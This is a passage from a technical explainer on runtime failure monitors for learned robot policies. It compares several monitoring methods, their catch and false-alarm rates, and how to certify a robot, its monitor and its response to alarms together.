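In the real-robot tests, the researchers also changed the conditions, starting the folding task with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula, and the cleaning task with a green towel instead of a white or gray one. Some monitors flagged nearly every successful run when they used thresholds from the familiar conditions. Recalibrating on successes from the new conditions helped, but these are hard to collect when the clone rarely succeeds there. Xu and colleagues point out that many flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved to count as failures.

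Another approach examines the clone's plans. Many policies predict several actions ahead and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. STAC measures how much the overlapping parts disagree. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) combines STAC with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing. The combined monitor, called Sentinel, needs the second check because a clone can fail while its plans remain consistent, like Cowling's policy that never moved the arm. STAC can also be slow. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, it sampled 256 plans at each step and took 1.45 seconds, while their best score took about 0.04 seconds. In nearly all the simulated settings, STAC detected failures only after an average successful run would have ended.

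FIPER, the monitor by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when two warnings occur at once. The first comes from random network distillation. The second comes from the entropy of the clone's possible actions, which is low when the sampled actions fall into a few tight clusters and high when they are spread out. Variance would be misleading, because a clone that can pass an obstacle on either side produces two very different sets of actions even when it is sure of both. FIPER adds up each score over a short recent period, so that one odd camera image doesn't stop the robot.

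Across three simulated and two real tasks, the results depended heavily on the type of threshold:

| Threshold | Guaranteed limit on false alarms | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant for the whole run | Yes | 59% | 13% |
| Band calibrated over the whole run | Yes | 72% | 16% |
| Separate threshold for each step | No | 91% | 35% |

The version that catches the most failures has no guarantee on false alarms over a whole run, because its limit applies to each step separately and so allows many more alarms over the run. Even the two guaranteed versions had more false alarms than the targets of 1% to 10%. One likely reason is that the tests included successes under changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The real tasks also had only ten calibration runs each, too few to guarantee any limit below 9%. The researchers chose the threshold type and the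 length of the recent period based on performance in the evaluation, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the monitor works.

### Predicting what the camera should show

Huang and colleagues' monitor scores how well the latest image follows from the preceding images and the commanded actions. This can reveal a needle slipping from the gripper even if no single image looks strange. They tested it on two simulated and two real tasks with a surgical robot and synthetic tissue, using 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones.

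With a camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. With a fixed camera, it detected only 46.2% of failures. The researchers had deliberately caused 230 of the failures, such as by opening the gripper or covering the image with simulated blood. The wrist monitor detected 98.7% of these, compared with 87.8% of the 90 failures that the clones produced on their own. The 87.8% figure is more relevant to an owner, though it too is based on a fixed number of each kind of failure rather than on how often each kind occurs.

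### Following the policy's attention

Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, monitor policies that follow written instructions. For an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", they calculate how strongly each part of the camera image influences the policy's next action. They then add up this influence over the named objects, the strongest competing object, all other objects and the gripper.

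The monitor compares the resulting pattern with that of one successful run of the same task, stretching or compressing time so that a slow run doesn't look like a failure. One score measures whether the attention has followed the expected sequence so far, and another measures whether the whole sequence has appeared. After the first two seconds, the monitor stops the robot if either score stays above its threshold for three seconds.

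The researchers tested four policies in simulation on 130 reworded instructions each. The last column of the table adds exact binomial bounds on the share of failures caught. These bounds assume that the failures are i.i.d.

| Policy | Failures caught | False stops | Median time of stop | 95% lower bound on share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s | 78% |
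| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s | 64% |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s | 82% |
| π₀.₅ | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s | 76% |

The monitor caught 87% to 100% of failures with 3% to 5% false stops. Darwish and colleagues note that these false-stop rates do not establish a bound for new runs. Their calibration uses the same successful runs to describe normal behavior and to set the threshold, which breaks the symmetry between old and new runs that the conformal proof needs. A version that used separate successful runs for each purpose restored the guarantee, but it caught only 76% of failures for the worst of the four policies.

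Most of the failures the monitor missed were physical near-misses, in which the policy attended to the right object but failed to grasp or place it. The monitor could also miss a failure in which an ice-pouring arm attends to the correct cup but knocks it over.

### Testing a safety certificate during the run

A monitor can also check whether the assumptions behind an earlier proof still hold. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a function B that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If B does not rise on average from one step to the next, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most B's value at the starting state. But a B learned from data may not meet this condition in every state, or may stop meeting it when the dynamics change.

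Their monitor works like the sequential tests for success rates, but it updates the evidence after each step of a run, multiplying it by

1 + λ · (new B − old B)

where the monitor chooses λ before the step and keeps it between 0 and 1/(old B), so the evidence can't become negative. If B rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and λ is 5, the evidence grows by a factor of 1.25. As long as the certificate is valid, the average factor is at most 1, so the evidence again has at most a probability of α of ever reaching 1/α. This guarantee requires no calibration runs.

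The monitor's 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm applies to each run separately. An owner who wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in 1,000 runs can divide the limit by 1,000, but this raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 20,000 and makes real problems harder to detect.

An alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction of failure. In one simulated system with added disturbances, 47% of runs raised an alarm, but none became unsafe. A run can also become unsafe without raising an alarm, because safety violations can occur by chance even when the certificate is valid.

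### Different policies need different monitors

In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) measured how well simple properties of the commands distinguish failed runs from successful ones for three kinds of cloned policy. VQ-BeT chooses from a learned list of action codes, ACT predicts chunks of continuous actions, and Diffusion Policy refines random noise into actions. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A score that is no better than chance gives 0.5.

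| Score | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often commands reverse direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerkiness | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Violations of a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Jerkiness is a good warning sign for VQ-BeT but not for Diffusion Policy, whose failures tend to be smooth. Speed limits may still prevent dangerous movements, but they are weak predictors of whether ACT or Diffusion Policy will complete the task. Gupta calculated the scores from whole simulated runs, so the results don't show how early each warning would come. ACT also performed a different task from the other two, which could explain part of the difference.

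In the attention study, which found similar variation, a monitor based on the policy's uncertainty caught 91% of failures for π₀.₅ and 15% for OpenVLA with the same stopping rule. An engineer who replaces the clone therefore can't assume that the old monitor will work equally well on the new one.

### What the clone and monitor achieve together

Let f be the clone's failure rate, c the share of failures the monitor catches, and s the share of successful runs it stops by mistake. Then

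undetected failures = f · (1 − c)

completed runs = (1 − f) · (1 − s)

Suppose the clone fails in 10% of runs, and the monitor catches 90% of failures and stops 5% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, 100 would fail without the monitor. It catches 90 of these and misses 10. It also stops 45 of the 900 runs that would have succeeded, which leaves 855. So 1% of all runs fail undetected, and 85.5% succeed.

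The monitor reduces unexpected failures by a factor of ten, but it also reduces completed work by 4.5 percentage points. It raises 135 alarms, a third of them false. If the clone failed in only 1% of runs, about 85% of the same monitor's alarms would be false, and the people responding might start to ignore them.

The next table applies the same calculation to some of the measured rates, again for a clone that fails in 10% of runs. The rates come from different tasks, so the table doesn't rank the monitors.

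| Monitor | Undetected failures | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical monitor, wrist camera | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| Attention monitor, OpenVLA | 1.3% | 85.7% |
| FIPER, band over the whole run | 2.8% | 75.6% |
| FIPER, separate threshold for each step | 0.9% | 58.5% |

FIPER's most sensitive version misses few failures, but it stops so many runs that would have succeeded that the robot completes little more than half its work. Whether this is acceptable depends on how harmful a failure is compared with a stop.

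### Late alarms and dangerous stops

A monitor can catch a failure too late to prevent it. Huang and colleagues count any alarm after a failure begins as a catch. Their average delay was 0.98 seconds, but it was 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unusual position. The attention monitor can't stop a run in its first five seconds, because it waits two seconds and then requires three seconds of deviation. If the ice-pouring arm had spilled its ice before the alarm in a fifth of the 90 caught failures, 28 runs in 1,000 would end in a spill instead of 10.

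Cao and colleagues measured this problem by running π₀.₅ on three simulated tasks and introducing faults, such as rotating its commands or pushing the robot's hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a defined workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the robot stopped and locked its brakes.

| Setting | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 46.11% | 6.67% |
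| Stop, full false-alarm guarantee | 22.22% | 5.56% |
| Stop, lower threshold early in the run | 10.56% | 5.56% |

The last setting prevented more unsafe runs because it required less evidence early on, but this raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. Even then, some faults pushed the arm out of the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger a stop. Stopping the arm also couldn't make it complete its task. After the researchers used data from the runs to correct the policy's actions, it completed 56% of the tasks.

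Locking the brakes suits an arm that is about to leave its workspace, but it would be a bad response for one holding a tilted cup, because the ice would keep falling out. Stopping can be even worse for a car in fast traffic or a drone in the air. Every false alarm then creates a danger that the clone alone would have avoided.

False alarms matter most when the policy is reliable. Suppose a cloned policy fails once in 1,000 runs, and its monitor catches 90% of failures but also stops 5% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, the monitor stops the robot about 51 times, almost always by mistake. If 2% of stops cause an accident, they add about one accident, while the monitor prevents at most 0.9, so the robot would be slightly safer without it. An engineer therefore has to design and test the response to an alarm as carefully as the alarm itself, and check whether a person will be free to help.

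### Certifying the monitor

A claim that a monitor catches at least 90% of failures needs the same kind of evidence as a claim about the cloned policy's success rate, except that only failed runs count. At 95% confidence, the monitor claim requires 29 independent failures if the monitor catches them all, or 46 if it misses one.

The better the clone, the more runs it takes to show that its monitor works. Collecting 29 failures takes about 290 runs if the clone fails in 10% of them, but about 29,000 if it fails in 0.1%. Causing failures on purpose is quicker, but the surgical results suggest that it can make a monitor look better than it is.

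The tester also has to let runs continue after an alarm, because otherwise nobody can tell which of the stopped runs would have failed. Darwish and colleagues recorded complete runs in simulation and worked out afterwards when the monitor would have stopped them. On a real robot, letting runs continue means allowing failures that the monitor may be meant to prevent.

As with test runs, the tester should plan for more than the minimum number of failures. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study software that answers only when its prediction seems reliable, and calculate how often a test of a given size will produce a certificate. Their calculation also applies to catch rates. If a monitor truly catches 95% of failures, the tester needs 179 failures for an 80% chance of certifying a catch rate of 90%. A clone that fails in 10% of its runs would take about 1,790 runs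 to produce that many. Certifying the catch rate separately for five kinds of failure would take 287 failures of each kind.

Priye and colleagues also tested whether monitoring can detect that a certificate no longer applies. They used text classifiers that sort users' requests, and turned some of the classifiers' confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests. The monitor, which checked for a change across many cases rather than a failure in a single one, detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. A score for unfamiliar inputs wouldn't have helped, because the inputs hadn't changed.

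The experiment didn't involve robots, but a slow rise in a cloned policy's failure rate is also hard to notice, so its owner may rely on an outdated certificate for a long time.

### Choosing between a bound and a monitor

| | Bound from test runs | Runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | i.i.d. runs of the clone | Successful runs to limit false alarms; failed runs to certify the catch rate |
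| What it says about the next run | The same success rate for every run in the population | Whether this run looks unusual so far |
| Rare failures | Failure rate of at most about 3/n after n runs without one | May catch a kind nobody has seen, but its catch rate is very hard to certify |
| Shift | Stops applying, without any warning | May raise an alarm, but its limit on false alarms stops applying |
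| Cost | Supervised test runs for each version | Computation at every step, lost runs and people to respond |

A bound is a better basis than a monitor for deciding whether to deploy the clone. It is also the only one of the two that offers protection when failures happen too fast for anyone to respond or when there is no safe way to stop. But it is a single figure for the whole population of runs, so the ice-pouring arm's certified 64.1% is the same whether the cup is within easy reach or at the edge of the table.

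A monitor is more useful when failures develop slowly, stopping is safe and someone can take over. In the example with 1,000 runs, two thirds of the runs with an alarm would have failed, compared with 1.2% of those without one. A bound on the average success rate doesn't show which runs are more likely to fail. A monitor may also react to a condition that nobody thought to test, such as a second red cup, though a conformal guarantee doesn't ensure this.

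The computation can be fast. Gupta's checks take about 13 microseconds per step, and the barrier monitor takes 0.43 milliseconds. Lost runs and the time people spend responding will often matter more than the computation time.

Most owners would want both a pre-deployment bound and a runtime monitor. The strongest evidence then comes from testing the clone, the monitor and the response to alarms as one system. The tester switches the monitor on and classifies each run as completed, stopped without harm, or harmful. Accidents caused by a stop and failures whose alarm came too late both count as harmful. The binomial bounds for test runs then apply directly to the share of runs with each outcome.

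Testing the clone and monitor together is more efficient than certifying each separately. Suppose the clone would fail in 29 of 290 runs, and the monitor prevents harm in all 29 without causing any in the others. Separate bounds limit the clone's failure rate to 13.4% and the monitor's miss rate to 9.8%. Multiplying them limits the rate of harmful runs to 1.3%, with at least 90% joint confidence. Counting harmful runs directly gives zero in 290, which limits their rate to 1.0% with 95% confidence. The direct count doesn't require knowing which of the stopped runs would have failed, so the monitor can stop the robot during the test.

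A low rate of harm isn't enough, because a robot that stops at the start of every run would also achieve it. The tester should therefore set a minimum completion rate in advance and use the same runs to bound the robot's actual completion rate, dividing the permitted error probability between the harm and completion bounds.

If the clone is very reliable, a joint test of this size shows little about the monitor's contribution. For a clone that fails once in 1,000 runs, most series of 290 runs contain no failure for the monitor to catch. The test still puts an upper bound on the harm from false stops, which may be the larger risk. Cao and colleagues instead introduced faults deliberately, which gave them many chances to measure the effect of stopping. Because they chose the faults, the 10.56% of unsafe runs in their experiment doesn't estimate the rate in any real workplace.

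The resulting certificate applies only to the tested combination of clone, threshold and response. Lowering the threshold after the test to catch more failures also changes how many runs the robot completes and how often it stops in an awkward position. If the tester recorded the scores, replaying them with the new threshold will show which runs would have stopped earlier, but not whether the arm would have been holding a full cup safely when it stopped.
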